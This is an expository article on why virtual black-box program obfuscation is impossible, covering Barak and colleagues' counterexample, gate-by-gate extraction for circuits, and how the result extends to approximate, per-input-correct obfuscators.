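# The impossibility of obfuscating programs approximately

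## What is black-box obfuscation, and why is it impossible for exact programs?

Program obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it still does its job but nobody can understand the code. Programmers do a crude version of this when they scramble variable names and complicate the control flow before shipping a product. Cryptographers have wanted a much stronger method that works on any program and makes its code as hard to understand as a well-encrypted message.

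With such a method, a firm could sell software without revealing its algorithm. It could also easily turn ordinary encryption into public-key encryption. The firm would write its secret key into an ordinary encryption program, obfuscate the program, and publish the result. Anyone could then encrypt messages, but only the holder of the key could decrypt them. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman suggested something of this kind in 1976 as a reason to believe that public-key encryption might be possible, before they had a working example.

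Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2012) that no general method of this strength exists. They first presented the result in a shorter version at a conference in 2001. Their proof constructs a family of programs that each contain a secret. Anyone who has code for one of these programs, however scrambled, can extract the secret, while someone who can only run the program has practically no chance of finding it.

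### What the definition demands

An ideally obfuscated program would act like a sealed device that takes inputs and returns outputs. Someone who can submit inputs to a program and see its outputs, but can't see its code, has *oracle access* to it. An obfuscated program must reveal at least as much as oracle access does, since anyone who has the program can run it. *Virtual black-box (VBB) obfuscation* requires that it reveal nothing more.

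Making this precise takes a little vocabulary. A *circuit* is a program with a fixed input length, written as a network of logic gates such as AND, OR and NOT. An algorithm is *efficient* if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. A quantity is *negligible* if it eventually drops below one over every polynomial, so that repeating an attack any feasible number of times will not make it matter. An obfuscator O is then a randomized algorithm that takes a circuit P and returns a circuit O(P), subject to three conditions:

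1. Functionality: O(P) gives the same output as P on every input.
2. Polynomial slowdown: O(P) is at most polynomially larger than P.
3. Virtual black box: for every efficient attacker A that reads O(P) and outputs a single bit, there is an efficient algorithm S, the *simulator*, that has only oracle access to P and outputs 1 with almost the same probability.

In symbols, the third condition reads

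| Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S^P = 1] | ≤ ε(|P|),

where S^P stands for the simulator with oracle access to P, and ε is a negligible function of the size of P. (The simulator also learns that size.) The size of P doubles here as the *security parameter*, the number that sets how much protection one is asking for. The simulator may depend on the attacker, but one simulator has to work for all programs P.

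The second condition rules out an obfuscator that prints a table of the circuit's outputs on all possible inputs. Such a table reveals nothing beyond the function itself, but for inputs of a few hundred bits it would be too large to fit in the universe.

The definition restricts attackers to one bit of output because the more demanding version, which allows longer outputs, fails immediately. As Zhandry (2016) points out in *Notes for Lecture 2*, an attacker who may output long strings can just output the obfuscated program. A simulator with only oracle access generally cannot produce any program with the same behaviour. One example is a *pseudorandom function*, or PRF, a keyed function that is easy to compute with the key but that oracle access cannot distinguish from a function chosen completely at random. Even a million queries don't help predict its value on a new input, so nobody can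 write a program for it from queries alone. The one-bit definition requires only that obfuscation protect every yes-or-no fact about a program that queries do not already reveal. Barak and colleagues proved that even this weakest version is impossible, which makes their result stronger.

### The counterexample

An attacker with a program's code has a short description of the function it computes, and can give that description to another program as input. A simulator that can only query the function has no such description to use. Barak and colleagues call this difference the essence of all their impossibility proofs. An attacker limited to one bit of output achieves little by printing a bit of the code, because the obfuscator can make each individual bit look like a coin toss.

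Let α and β be two secret strings, each k bits long and chosen at random. Program C outputs β when its input is α, and k zeros on every other input. Program D takes a program as its input, runs that program on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

An attacker given obfuscated versions of C and D can run the obfuscated D on the code of the obfuscated C, without trying to read either one. By the functionality condition, the obfuscated programs behave like the originals. Since C maps α to β, the output is always 1. If C is replaced with a program Z that outputs zeros on all inputs, the same attack outputs 0 unless β is all zeros, which has probability 1/2ᵏ. This one-bit output therefore distinguishes C from Z almost perfectly.

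A simulator with only oracle access to C and D is very unlikely to get anything but zeros from them. To get a nonzero output from C, it has to submit α, which is one of 2ᵏ strings. To get a 1 from D, it has to submit a program that maps α to β. It can query C but doesn't have C's code, and any program it writes itself amounts to a guess at β. Block (2026) shows in *Lecture 19* that, for a closely related program, q queries reveal anything with probability at most 2q/2ᵏ. For k = 128 and 10¹⁸ queries, that is less than 1 in 10²⁰.

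So the simulator behaves practically the same whether it queries C or Z. But the third condition requires it to match an attacker that always outputs 1 in one case and almost never does in the other. No simulator can meet this condition, so the supposed obfuscator does not exist.

D as described might never halt, because its input could be a program that loops forever. Barak and colleagues therefore have D stop each run after a fixed polynomial number of steps. Polynomial slowdown (which also limits running time for programs without a fixed input length) guarantees that the obfuscated C finishes before the cutoff.

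The attack also needs adapting because it used two obfuscated programs, while the definition concerns only one. C and D can be combined into a single program F, which takes one extra input bit and behaves like C when that bit is 0 and like D when it is 1. Oracle access to F amounts to oracle access to C and D separately, so the simulator gains nothing. The attacker makes two copies of the obfuscated F and fixes the extra bit to 0 in the first and to 1 in the second. This gives working code for C and D, and the attack proceeds as before. Block's more compact version uses a single program that outputs β on input α, outputs a third secret γ on any program that maps α to β, and otherwise outputs an error symbol. Running an obfuscated copy of this program on its own code therefore produces γ.

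### Why circuits need more

This argument works for Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of programs that accept inputs of any length. It doesn't work for circuits, because their input length is fixed.

D takes the code of C as its input, so that input must be long enough to hold the code. This is possible when the two circuits are obfuscated separately, because polynomial slowdown limits the size of the obfuscated C and D can be designed with a long enough input. It fails when the two circuits are joined into a single circuit F. The attacker's code for C is then the entire obfuscated F with one bit fixed, which is as large as the code for D. Since a circuit is larger than its own input, the code for C is always too long for D. Lengthening D's input doesn't help, because it makes F larger too. The lecture notes *Program Obfuscation* remark that Turing machines can "eat themselves",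 whereas circuits need help to do so.

Barak and colleagues supply the help by changing D so that it never has to take in the whole of C. The attacker runs C on α instead, one gate at a time, and D assists with each gate. Encryption keeps α hidden along the way. The new D contains α, β and a secret encryption key, and it answers queries of three types:

- Given a position i, it returns an encryption of the i-th bit of α.
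- Given two encrypted bits and the truth table of a two-input gate, it decrypts the bits, applies the gate, and returns an encryption of the result.
- Given k encrypted bits, it decrypts them and, if they spell out β, returns α in the clear. Otherwise it returns zeros.

C takes about one query per gate, and each query is short no matter how large C is.

The second type of query imitates *homomorphic encryption*, which lets anyone compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Craig Gentry published the first plausible construction of such a scheme in 2009, but the 2001 proof didn't need one, because D holds the key and can do the decrypting itself. Zhandry and Block both present a simpler version of the proof that uses true homomorphic encryption, so the attacker can evaluate the gates alone and needs D only at the beginning and the end.

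### A small circuit, gate by gate

Take k = 2, with α = 10 and β = 01. (Secrets this short protect nothing, since four guesses would find α, but the steps are the same at any length.) C should output 01 on input 10, and 00 on the other three inputs. Suppose that the attacker extracts the following circuit for C, with input bits x₁ and x₂:

- Gate 1 computes NOT x₂.
- Gate 2 computes x₁ AND gate 1.
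- Gate 3 computes gate 2 AND x₂.

The first output bit comes from gate 3 and the second from gate 2. Gate 3 always gives 0, because gate 2 can be 1 only when x₂ is 0. An obfuscator might add clutter like gate 3.

The attacker can read this wiring but does not know α. The table shows the six queries to D. The attacker sees only ciphertexts, written c₁ to c₅, until the last reply. The right-hand column gives the values they encrypt.

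| Query | The attacker submits | Reply | Hidden value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Position 1 | c₁ | 1, first bit of α |
| 2 | Position 2 | c₂ | 0, second bit of α |
| 3 | c₂, c₂, NAND | c₃ | 1, output of gate 1 |
| 4 | c₁, c₃, AND | c₄ | 1, output of gate 2 |
| 5 | c₄, c₂, AND | c₅ | 0, output of gate 3 |
| 6 | c₅, c₄ | 10 | none: the reply is α itself |

D accepts only two-input gates, so the third query computes NOT by applying NAND, the negation of AND, to two copies of a bit. In the last query, the attacker submits the two encrypted output bits of C in order. They decrypt to 01, which is β, so D returns α.

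The attacker can now run the circuit on 10 and see 01, a nonzero output, so the circuit must be C and not Z. If it had been Z, the final pair would have decrypted to 00, D would have returned zeros, and Z would have output zeros on them. Even if the obfuscator had wired C differently, with thousands of pointless gates, the attacker would have recovered the same α using more queries.

A simulator can send D the same types of query and evaluate its own circuits on the encrypted α. But it doesn't have the list of C's gates, so it has no circuit that turns α into β.

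It is harder to prove that the encrypted bits don't help the simulator, because the second type of query lets it manipulate ciphertexts in ways that ordinary encryption doesn't have to withstand. Barak and colleagues start with queries of the third type. These are useless without an encryption of β, and nothing else that D returns depends on β, so the simulator could find one only by luck. They then imagine replacing D's replies to the gate queries, one after another, with encryptions of 0. If any replacement noticeably changed the simulator's behaviour, the simulator could be used to tell encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1, which a secure scheme rules out. The scheme has to be secure even against someone who could earlier decrypt ciphertexts of their choice, as the one below is. Finally, they replace the encrypted bits of α in the same way. Nothing in the simulator's view then depends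 on α, so it can only guess α, and its queries to C are no more likely to contain α.

The encryption scheme encrypts a bit b by choosing a random string r, applying a pseudorandom function to r under the secret key, and flipping b if the result is 1. The ciphertext consists of r and the possibly flipped bit. Because D is a deterministic circuit, it derives each r from the query using a second pseudorandom function.

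### What the theorem says

The construction needs pseudorandom functions, which cryptographers can build from any *one-way function*, a function f that is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given f(x) for a random x, any efficient algorithm has only a negligible probability of finding an input with that output. Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate, since recovering the primes from the product appears to be hard. Most of cryptography depends on one-way functions, so assuming that they exist is among the mildest assumptions in the field. Under that assumption, Barak and colleagues proved that no VBB obfuscator works for all circuits.

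They also proved the stronger result that there is an *unobfuscatable family*, a family of programs whose secret stays hidden under oracle access but can be extracted from any code that computes the same function. To build it, they add a third part to C and D. On input α, this part outputs the complete description of D and another random string γ, and on any other input it outputs zeros. An efficient algorithm that recovers such a secret from code is called an *extractor*. The extractor here finds α by the gate-by-gate method and feeds it to the other parts, which return β, D and γ. These are everything that went into the original program, so the extractor can write out the original source code exactly, in time roughly quadratic in the running time of the code it started from. With oracle access alone, γ is indistinguishable from random noise. This extractor works only on code that computes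 the function exactly, but further arguments extend the proof to inexact programs.

The impossibility holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited computing time, because the extractor works on any equivalent code, however long it took to produce. It also holds if the obfuscator only has to work on the programs in this family, or on some non-negligible fraction of them, or only has to hide one bit of γ from one attacker whose method is public in advance.

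The argument so far assumes that one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, as *Program Obfuscation* notes, and Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, still treated whether P equals NP as an unsolved question in late November 2026. But Barak and colleagues could drop the assumption for efficient (polynomial-time) obfuscators, because an efficient VBB obfuscator would itself provide a one-way function.

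To see how, take a circuit that outputs a single bit b on a secret input α and outputs 0 everywhere else. Define f(α, b, r) as the obfuscated version of this circuit, where r records the obfuscator's coin tosses. Computing f is easy because the obfuscator is efficient. Suppose somebody could invert f, finding some α, b and r that produce a given obfuscated circuit. The b they find must be the true one, because obfuscation preserves the function and only a circuit with b = 1 ever outputs a 1. So inverting f reveals b. But someone with only oracle access can hardly do better than a coin toss at guessing b unless they happen to query α, and VBB security implies that the same is true of anyone who holds the code. Inverting f must therefore be hard, so f is one-way.

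If one-way functions exist, the counterexample defeats every general VBB obfuscator. If they do not, no efficient VBB obfuscator exists either, because such an obfuscator could be used to construct a one-way function. Efficient general-purpose VBB obfuscation is therefore unconditionally impossible. Ruling out obfuscators with unlimited time still requires assuming that one-way functions exist, because a slow obfuscator would not make f easy to compute.

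None of this shows that any particular useful program resists obfuscation. C joined to D has no use beyond proving this theorem, and Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived". Some programs are trivially safe because a person can learn the whole function from queries, so the code reveals nothing more. *Point functions*, which respond to a single secret input, much as a password check does, are a more interesting case. Goldwasser and Kalai, in *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input*, recall that Canetti and Wee had shown how to obfuscate these under various complexity assumptions. C is a point function too, so the impossibility comes less from C than from joining it to D, which gives the attacker a way to use C's code.

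It is less clear how much obfuscation is possible for programs that are not contrived. Restricting attention to simple programs does not help much, because under widely believed assumptions, such as the hardness of factoring, the counterexample can be implemented by constant-depth threshold circuits, a very limited kind of computation. Barak and colleagues add that a class of programs too weak to contain the counterexample would also lack many of the programs that cryptographers care about. Goldwasser and Kalai are more pessimistic about ordinary software, arguing that it is unlikely that most programs of interest can be obfuscated when the attacker may have information besides the code.

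## What can "approximately the same program" mean?

A single wrong answer on the right input can make the extractor for the unobfuscatable family fail. One might therefore try to make black-box obfuscation possible by letting the obfuscator introduce errors. Many programs are useful despite their bugs. For example, a spam filter that misclassifies one extra message in a hundred is still worth installing.

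But "wrong 1% of the time" can mean several things, because the obfuscator makes random choices and the user's input may be random too. The obfuscator can therefore produce many different programs from the same original. We can picture a grid with a row for each of these programs and a column for each input, with a cross wherever the program gives the wrong answer on that input. The definitions below limit the crosses in different ways.

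### Every input is probably right

Barak and colleagues limit the crosses in each column. They call a randomly produced circuit O(P) an ε-approximate implementation of P if, for every input x,

Pr[O(P)(x) = P(x)] ≥ 1 − ε,

where the probability is over the obfuscator's coins alone. This is *per-input approximation*. They want ε to be negligible, but the definition makes sense for any value.

A user who chooses an input before the obfuscator makes its random choices gets the right answer with probability at least 1 − ε, however unusual the input. The user can reduce the chance of error by taking the majority answer from several independently obfuscated versions. With ε = 0.01 and three versions, the majority answer fails only when at least two versions are wrong, which happens less than 0.03% of the time.

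A malicious obfuscator can still put errors into every program it makes, as long as they fall on different inputs from one program to the next. It can also make a program's errors depend on that program's own code. Suppose it picks at random from exponentially many circuits for the same function, and makes each one wrong on a single input that depends on the circuit's wiring. Any fixed input almost never fails, but someone who reads the code before choosing inputs may hit the bad input every time. Barak and colleagues describe a "vicious" implementation of this kind that defeats their original extractor, whose queries to D follow the gates of C.

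The word "approximate" sometimes has a stricter meaning. *On Obfuscating Point Functions* (Wee, 2005) requires the obfuscated program to be correct on every input, except with negligible probability over the obfuscator's coins. Wee's obfuscated point function needs this exception because it stores a randomized 3n-bit fingerprint of its n-bit secret instead of the secret itself. Any two given strings have the same fingerprint with probability 1/2³ⁿ, and there are fewer than 2²ⁿ pairs of strings, so the probability that some pair collides is below 1/2ⁿ. The impossibility result still holds for this kind of approximation, because the original extractor works whenever the program is exactly right, which is nearly always.

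### Most inputs are right

Canetti, Kalai and Paneth (2015), in *On Obfuscation with Random Oracles*, limit the crosses in the grid as a whole. They require that

Pr[O(P)(x) ≠ P(x)] ≤ ε,

where the probability now covers both the obfuscator's coins and a random input x from a stated distribution. This is *average-case approximation*.

Under this definition, the obfuscator may pick 1% of the inputs and make every program it outputs wrong on all of them, so voting among several versions doesn't help. Yang, Yu and colleagues draw the same contrast in *Public-Key Watermarking Schemes for Pseudorandom Functions*, where they explain that an extractor for this setting has to work even if the circuit is certain to be wrong on particular inputs, provided that there are few of them. A malicious obfuscator would spoil the inputs that an extractor needs most, which for the program C means the single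 input α. This uses very little of the permitted error, because α is only one of C's 2ᵏ inputs.

Barak and colleagues avoided this definition because they wanted an obfuscated program to be able to replace the original in any application. They give signature verification as an example where the definition fails. A verifier takes a message and a string, and accepts if the string is a valid signature for the message, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Suppose that signatures are 256 bits long and that each message has exactly one valid signature. The verifier then accepts a random input with probability 1/2²⁵⁶. A program that always rejects therefore agrees with the verifier on almost every input, but it is useless because it rejects every valid signature.

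Per-input approximation rules this program out, because the approximation must hold for every input, however rare, and the program is always wrong on a message with its genuine signature. A different distribution could also expose the problem. If half of the test inputs carried genuine signatures, agreement would fall to one half. A figure for agreement therefore means little unless one knows the input distribution.

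Wee describes an earlier construction that guarantees *computational functionality*, meaning that the obfuscated program may have errors, but no efficient algorithm can find one. Even the always-reject program could meet this requirement if the algorithm doesn't have the signing key, since finding an error would mean forging a signature.

Average-case approximation is still good enough for some purposes, as Barak and colleagues acknowledge. They left open whether obfuscators of this weaker kind exist.

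### How the two definitions are related

Per-input approximation with error ε means that, on every input, the obfuscated program's output differs from the original's with probability at most ε over the obfuscator's random choices. This implies average-case approximation with the same ε for every input distribution fixed in advance, because the average of probabilities that are each at most ε is also at most ε.

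An attacker usually holds just one obfuscated program, though, and wants to know how closely it matches the original. Let e be the fraction of inputs on which the two programs differ. This fraction depends on the obfuscator's coin tosses, but its average over them is at most ε. If e exceeded √ε with probability greater than √ε, its average would exceed √ε × √ε = ε, a contradiction. So with probability at least 1 − √ε, the obfuscated program agrees with the original on at least a fraction 1 − √ε of inputs.

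For ε = 0.01, the square root is 0.1, so at least 90% of the time the obfuscator produces a program that is right on at least 90% of inputs. The square root is convenient because it makes these two percentages equal, but the same argument works for other thresholds. For example, the program is wrong on half or more of the inputs with probability at most 0.01/0.5, or 2%.

We can compare what the definitions permit using a grid whose rows are 100 possible obfuscated programs and whose columns are 100 inputs, with all programs equally likely and all inputs equally likely. A cross marks an input on which a program gives the wrong output. If 100 of the 10,000 squares contain a cross, the average-case error is 1% wherever the crosses are.

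| Position of the 100 errors | Highest error rate on a fixed input | Lowest agreement of any program |
|---|---|---|
| One in each row and each column | 1% | 99% |
| Ten in each of ten rows, all in different columns | 1% | 90% |
| All in one row | 1% | 0% |
| All in one column | 100% | 99% |

If all the errors are in one row, then one time in a hundred the obfuscator produces a program that fails on every input. This satisfies the per-input definition with ε = 0.01, so that definition doesn't guarantee that every program is good. If all the errors are in one column, every program agrees with the original on 99% of inputs but fails on the same input, so high agreement doesn't imply a low error on each input.

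Canetti and colleagues use a similar averaging step when agreement is only a little better than one half. Suppose agreement averages 60% over the obfuscator's coins. Then at least 5% of the obfuscated programs must agree with the original on 55% of inputs or more. If fewer did, the average would be below 0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 55%, which is about 57%. An extractor that needs only 55% agreement would therefore succeed at least one time in twenty, far more often than VBB security allows.

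### Refusing to answer

Bitansky and Paneth (2013), in *On the impossibility of approximate obfuscation and applications to resettable cryptography*, also consider programs that may output an error symbol instead of an answer but never output a wrong answer. On a random input, the probability of an error symbol may be close to 1.

A malicious program of this kind can be nearly useless. It might answer only 1% of inputs, and its designer can choose which ones, perhaps leaving out any that look like an extractor's queries. But users can always tell when it fails, which they can't do with a program that is merely right on most inputs.

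Neither kind of approximation includes the other. If a refusal counts as an error, a program that answers 1% of inputs has an agreement of 1%. A program that answers every input but is wrong on 1% of them breaks the rule against errors. When outputs are a single bit, a coin toss can replace each refusal, so a program that answers 1% of inputs would be right on about 50.5%, slightly better than chance. With long outputs, a guess is almost never right, so replacing refusals with guesses barely raises agreement.

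Programs like this come up naturally in cryptographic protocols. In Bitansky and Paneth's *From the Impossibility of Obfuscation to a New Non-Black-Box Simulation Technique*, one party evaluates a secret function on inputs that the other party supplies, and must prove at every step that it is following the protocol. It can stop responding, but it can't pass off a wrong value as correct, so its code acts as a program that sometimes refuses to evaluate the function but practically never gets it wrong. The protocol also hides the inputs from this party, so it can't choose which ones to refuse, though the general definition allows that choice.

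### Why one half is a natural limit

If a program may be wrong on too many inputs, it can become unclear which function it approximates. Suppose two functions f and g have different secrets and never give the same output. (Two unrelated functions with 128-bit outputs come very close to this, because they agree on a given input with probability 1/2¹²⁸.) A program that computes f(x) when the first bit of x is 0 and g(x) when it is 1 agrees with each function on a uniformly random input with probability exactly 1/2.

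This program approximates f and g equally well, so an extractor given its code cannot tell whether to return the secret of f or of g. Bitansky and Paneth give this as the reason for stopping at one half, because below that level of agreement the original function is "not uniquely defined".

The ambiguity disappears when the threshold is just above one half. A program that agreed with f on more than half of the inputs and with g on more than half would have to agree with both on at least one input. This is impossible because f and g differ on every input.

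The threshold is higher if the functions resemble each other. Suppose that f and g already agree on 80% of inputs. Splitting the other 20% equally gives a program that agrees with each of them on 90%, so even 90% agreement can leave it ambiguous which function the program approximates. Functions with one-bit outputs tend to have this problem, because two random ones agree on about half of their inputs, and splitting the rest gives a program that agrees with each on about 75%. To lower the threshold to one half, an impossibility proof needs functions with long outputs that differ almost everywhere when their secrets differ. Bitansky and Paneth found such a family and proved impossibility down to that limit.

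The mixed program does not prove that obfuscation becomes possible at one half, because its code might reveal both secrets in full, even though the attacker would not know which one belonged to the original program.

### Functions that anyone can copy

Functions that an efficient algorithm can learn exactly from queries are easy to obfuscate. As Barak and colleagues point out, the obfuscator can run the learning algorithm, answer its queries using P, and publish the program that the algorithm outputs. A simulator with oracle access to P can do the same and give the result to the attacker, so the obfuscation is secure even against attackers who may output long strings. Conversely, Wee proved that if an obfuscator is secure against such attackers, the functions it obfuscates can be learned exactly from queries.

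Allowing errors on some inputs makes many more functions easy in this way. Suppose P takes a 128-bit number and outputs 1 if it is at least as large as a secret threshold, and 0 otherwise. P also has a back door that outputs a password on one secret input. Nobody could find the back door with any feasible number of queries. But each well-chosen query halves the range in which the threshold can lie, so seven queries narrow it down to 1/128 of the original range. A program based on those seven answers agrees with P on more than 99% of inputs. It is also a safe average-case obfuscation of P, because it contains only what the queries revealed, which does not include the password. People who train a copy of a neural network on the network's own answers rely on the same principle.

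Software watermarking, which hides an identifying mark in a program, has a similar limitation. Yang and colleagues recall an earlier proof that nobody can watermark learnable functions. A thief could learn an unmarked copy of such a function by querying the marked program.

For C, the obfuscator doesn't even need queries. C outputs zeros on every input except α, so a program that always outputs zeros agrees with it on all but one of 2ᵏ inputs. This program doesn't depend on α or β, so it cannot reveal anything about them. Cryptographers call functions *evasive* if they are zero almost everywhere and the exceptions are hard to find. Brakerski, Brzuska and Fleischhacker faced the same obstacle when they studied a weaker security goal in *On Statistically Secure Obfuscation with Approximate Correctness* (2016). Earlier proofs for exact programs had relied on evasive functions, but those can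 always be obfuscated approximately, so Brakerski and colleagues used a pseudorandom function instead.

An impossibility proof for average-case approximation therefore needs functions that are hard to learn even approximately, such as pseudorandom functions. The secret must also be extractable from code that is often wrong. Extraction can't depend on a single special input like α, because the obfuscated program could be wrong on that input and still be a valid approximation.

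Per-input approximation is easier to rule out. The all-zero program does not count as an approximation of C under that definition, because it always fails on α. Barak and colleagues could therefore keep C and D, and only had to make the extractor's queries depend less closely on the code it was reading.

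## Is obfuscation possible if each input may fail with small probability?

Black-box obfuscation remains impossible even if the obfuscated program may err on each input with negligible probability. Barak and colleagues announced this result in their 2001 conference paper and proved it in the full version of August 2001. They kept the programs from the proof for exact obfuscation almost unchanged. The main difficulty was stopping the obfuscator from predicting the extractor's queries.

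### How rare errors defeat the exact extractor

The extractor for exact programs reads the gates of C and evaluates them on an encrypted copy of α with D's help. It runs the other two parts of the program, D and a third part that reveals γ on input α, without reading their gates.

If each input fails with negligible probability and the extractor makes a few thousand queries, we can expect all the answers to be right as long as the queries don't depend on the obfuscator's coin tosses. Some of them don't. For instance, the extractor always queries D for encryptions of bits 1 to k of α and runs the third part on α, whatever the coin tosses were.

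The gate queries differ in that each one contains ciphertexts that D returned earlier. Because D is deterministic, those ciphertexts depend on which gates the extractor has already evaluated, and the obfuscator chose those gates.

Suppose a circuit has to compute NOT. It can feed two copies of a bit into a NAND gate, or into a NOR gate, and the result is the same. But the two gates lead to different queries, so D returns different encryptions of the same bit. An obfuscator can exploit this as follows:

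1. It inserts a chain of 128 NOT gates between the first input of C and everything that uses that input. The gates cancel in pairs, so C still computes the same function.
2. It tosses a coin for each gate to decide between NAND and NOR. This gives 2¹²⁸ possible circuits. If ciphertexts are long enough, practically every circuit leads the extractor to a different query at the end of the chain.
3. It works out what that last query will be, and changes D to return an encryption of the wrong bit there.

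Any fixed input to D now fails with probability of about 1/2¹²⁸, because the coin tosses would have to lead to exactly that input. The per-input definition allows this, but the extractor always makes the corrupted query. It then continues with the wrong first bit of α, so C produces encrypted zeros instead of β, and D's last reply is zeros.

The attack works because the extractor is a known, deterministic algorithm, so the obfuscator can run it in advance. Barak and colleagues therefore made the extractor choose its queries partly at random.

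### Fresh encryptions and the factor of 64

If the extractor could replace each ciphertext with a fresh random encryption of the same bit before using it, a gate query would depend on the obfuscator's circuit only through the two encrypted bits and the gate's truth table. Each bit has two possible values. A two-input gate has four possible inputs and therefore 2⁴ = 16 possible truth tables, so there would be 2 × 2 × 16 = 64 cases.

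In one of these cases, such as NAND applied to two encrypted 1s, each particular query fails with probability at most ε over the obfuscator's coins. A query chosen at random from the case therefore also fails with probability at most ε.

This would settle the matter if the obfuscator had to name the case in advance. But it designs C's gates and D's errors together, so it can use whichever case the finished D handles worst. Let eᵢ(F) be the fraction of queries in case i that the obfuscated program F answers wrongly. Each eᵢ(F) averages at most ε over the obfuscator's coins, and the largest of the 64 numbers is no bigger than their sum, so

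E[maxᵢ eᵢ(F)] ≤ E[e₁(F) + … + e₆₄(F)] ≤ 64ε.

Barak and colleagues thus bound the chance of a wrong answer at each gate by 64ε, even if the obfuscator picks the gate after its errors are set. Before the repair, the obfuscator could choose among exponentially many queries.

An obfuscator could pick one of the 64 remaining cases at random, answer every query in that case wrongly, and wire C so that its output depends on a gate in that case. Any fixed query would then fail with probability at most 1/64, but this extractor would fail every time.

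An attacker could reduce the number 64 by first rewriting C's code using only NAND gates, which takes at most five for each original gate. Every gate then has the same truth table, so only four cases remain and the error is at most 4ε per NAND gate, or 20ε per original gate.

### Why the caller must not choose the randomness

The extractor can't make fresh encryptions by itself because it doesn't have the key. Each ciphertext consists of a random string s and a bit that the keyed pseudorandom function may have flipped, and determining whether to flip the bit for a new s requires the key. The fresh randomness therefore has to come from D.

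The simplest idea is to add an extra string r to each gate query and have D use r as the s in its reply. An extractor that picks r at random would get a random encryption of the right bit.

Unfortunately, anyone with oracle access could also pick r, and they need not pick it at random. Suppose someone asks D for the first bit of α and receives the string s followed by a 1. They then send a gate query with any two ciphertexts, a truth table that always gives 0, and r = s. D replies with an encryption of 0 that uses the same s. If this reply is s followed by 0, the pseudorandom function doesn't flip bits at s, so the first bit of α must be 1. If it is s followed by 1, the function does flip them, and the first bit of α must be 0.

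Two queries per bit are enough to recover α, so a 128-bit α takes 256 queries. With α, the simulator can learn everything an attacker can extract from the code, so the proof of impossibility fails.

### Randomness that the caller can refresh but not control

D should use randomness that is uniformly distributed whenever the caller picks r at random, but that the caller cannot steer to a particular value. Barak and colleagues get this from an *invoker-randomizable pseudorandom function*, where the invoker is whoever makes the query. This is a keyed function f(x, r) with n-bit outputs and an n-bit r, such that

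1. f is a pseudorandom function, and
2. for every key and every x, the map from r to f(x, r) is a permutation of the n-bit strings, meaning that it produces each string exactly once.

In D, x is the rest of the gate query, namely the two ciphertexts and the truth table. D decrypts the two bits, applies the gate, and encrypts the result using f(x, r) as the random string.

With n = 2, part of such a function might look like this:

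| | r = 00 | r = 01 | r = 10 | r = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First query x | 10 | 00 | 11 | 01 |
| Second query x | 01 | 11 | 00 | 10 |
| Third query x | 00 | 10 | 01 | 11 |

Every row contains each of the four strings once. If the extractor picks a column at random, it gets each string with probability 1/4, whichever row the obfuscator's circuit determines. But someone who wants a reply encrypted with the string 00 would have to know which column contains it, and that column changes from row to row. With n = 128, finding the right column by trial would take about 2¹²⁷ queries on average.

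A permutation makes the randomness exactly uniform for every key and every x, so the bound of 64ε needs no correction. An ordinary pseudorandom function would not guarantee this, because pseudorandomness only protects against parties that don't have the key, and the obfuscator gets the key from D's source code. Even a truly random function, with x fixed and n large, would miss about 37% of the n-bit strings as r varies and produce many of the others more than once.

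To build f, Barak and colleagues combine two standard tools. One is an ordinary pseudorandom function g. The other is a *pseudorandom permutation family* p, a collection of keyed permutations that oracle access cannot distinguish from random ones. Michael Luby and Charles Rackoff had shown in 1988 how to construct such a family from any pseudorandom function. The combined function is

f(x, r) = p_{g(x)}(r).

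The function f uses g to turn x into a key, then applies the permutation with that key to r. The key of f is the key of g.

The second property is immediate. Once x is fixed, so is g(x), and p with a fixed key is a permutation.

The proof of the first property replaces the two tools with truly random functions, one at a time. It first replaces g. Anyone with oracle access who noticed the change could distinguish g from a random function, which nobody can do efficiently. Each x now has its own random key for p. The proof then replaces the permutation under each of these keys with a random function of r. Again, anyone who noticed would have broken p. The resulting function gives an independent random output for every pair (x, r), unless two values of x received the same key, which is unlikely. The original f must therefore look random too.

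A permutation never repeats an output for the same x, but this is hard to detect because repeats are very rare even in a truly random function. With n = 128, a billion queries to a truly random function would produce a repeat with probability below 1 in 10²⁰.

The new D still hides α from someone with only oracle access. Because f is pseudorandom, D's outputs look like encryptions made with truly random strings, so the earlier argument applies. Someone can vary r to get many encryptions of the same bit, but a secure scheme remains secure even then.

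### Adding up the errors

We can bound the extractor's total chance of failure by comparing two runs that use the same random choices, one with the obfuscated D and one with the original D. The runs are identical until the obfuscated D makes its first mistake, so it is enough to add up its chances of a mistake on the queries that the extractor would make to the original.

The extractor needs to refresh the encrypted bits of α, because D always answers a given position query with the same ciphertext. It can do this by sending D two copies of the ciphertext, the truth table for AND, and a random r. D then returns a fresh encryption of the same bit, since ANDing a bit with itself leaves it unchanged. The extractor can refresh C's encrypted output bits in the same way before submitting them, in case several outputs share a wire.

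The final query is then a list of fresh encryptions of the bits of β. C outputs β on α regardless of how the obfuscator wires it, so this query contains no information about the wiring and fails with probability at most ε.

For example, suppose that k is 128, C's code has 1,000 gates, and ε is one in a million.

| Step | Number | Error bound for each | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the encrypted bits of α | 128 | ε | 0.0128% |
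| Refreshing the bits of α and of the output | 256 | ε | 0.0256% |
| Evaluating gates | 1,000 | 64ε | 6.4% |
| Submitting the encrypted output | 1 | ε | 0.0001% |
| Running C and the third part on α | 2 | ε | 0.0002% |

The total is just under 6.44%, so the extractor recovers the complete source code at least 93.5% of the time. Nearly all of the possible error comes from the gates.

A thousand gates is an optimistic estimate. The extractor's code for C is the whole obfuscated program with a few input bits fixed, so it can include all the gates of D. With a million gates, ε would have to be one in a billion to give a similar result. If ε stays at one in a million, the bound of 64ε per gate reaches 100% at about 15,600 gates and becomes useless.

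The general theorem takes this growth into account. Barak and colleagues define a *strongly unobfuscatable family* as an unobfuscatable family for which a single efficient extractor A satisfies

Pr[A(P′) = P] ≥ 1 − ε · p(k)

for every program P in the family and every ε-approximate implementation P′ of it. Here p(k) is a polynomial in the security parameter k, unrelated to the permutation p above. The probability covers the random choices of both the obfuscator and the extractor. In the example, p(k) is 64 times the number of gates plus 3k + 3, and polynomial slowdown keeps the number of gates polynomial.

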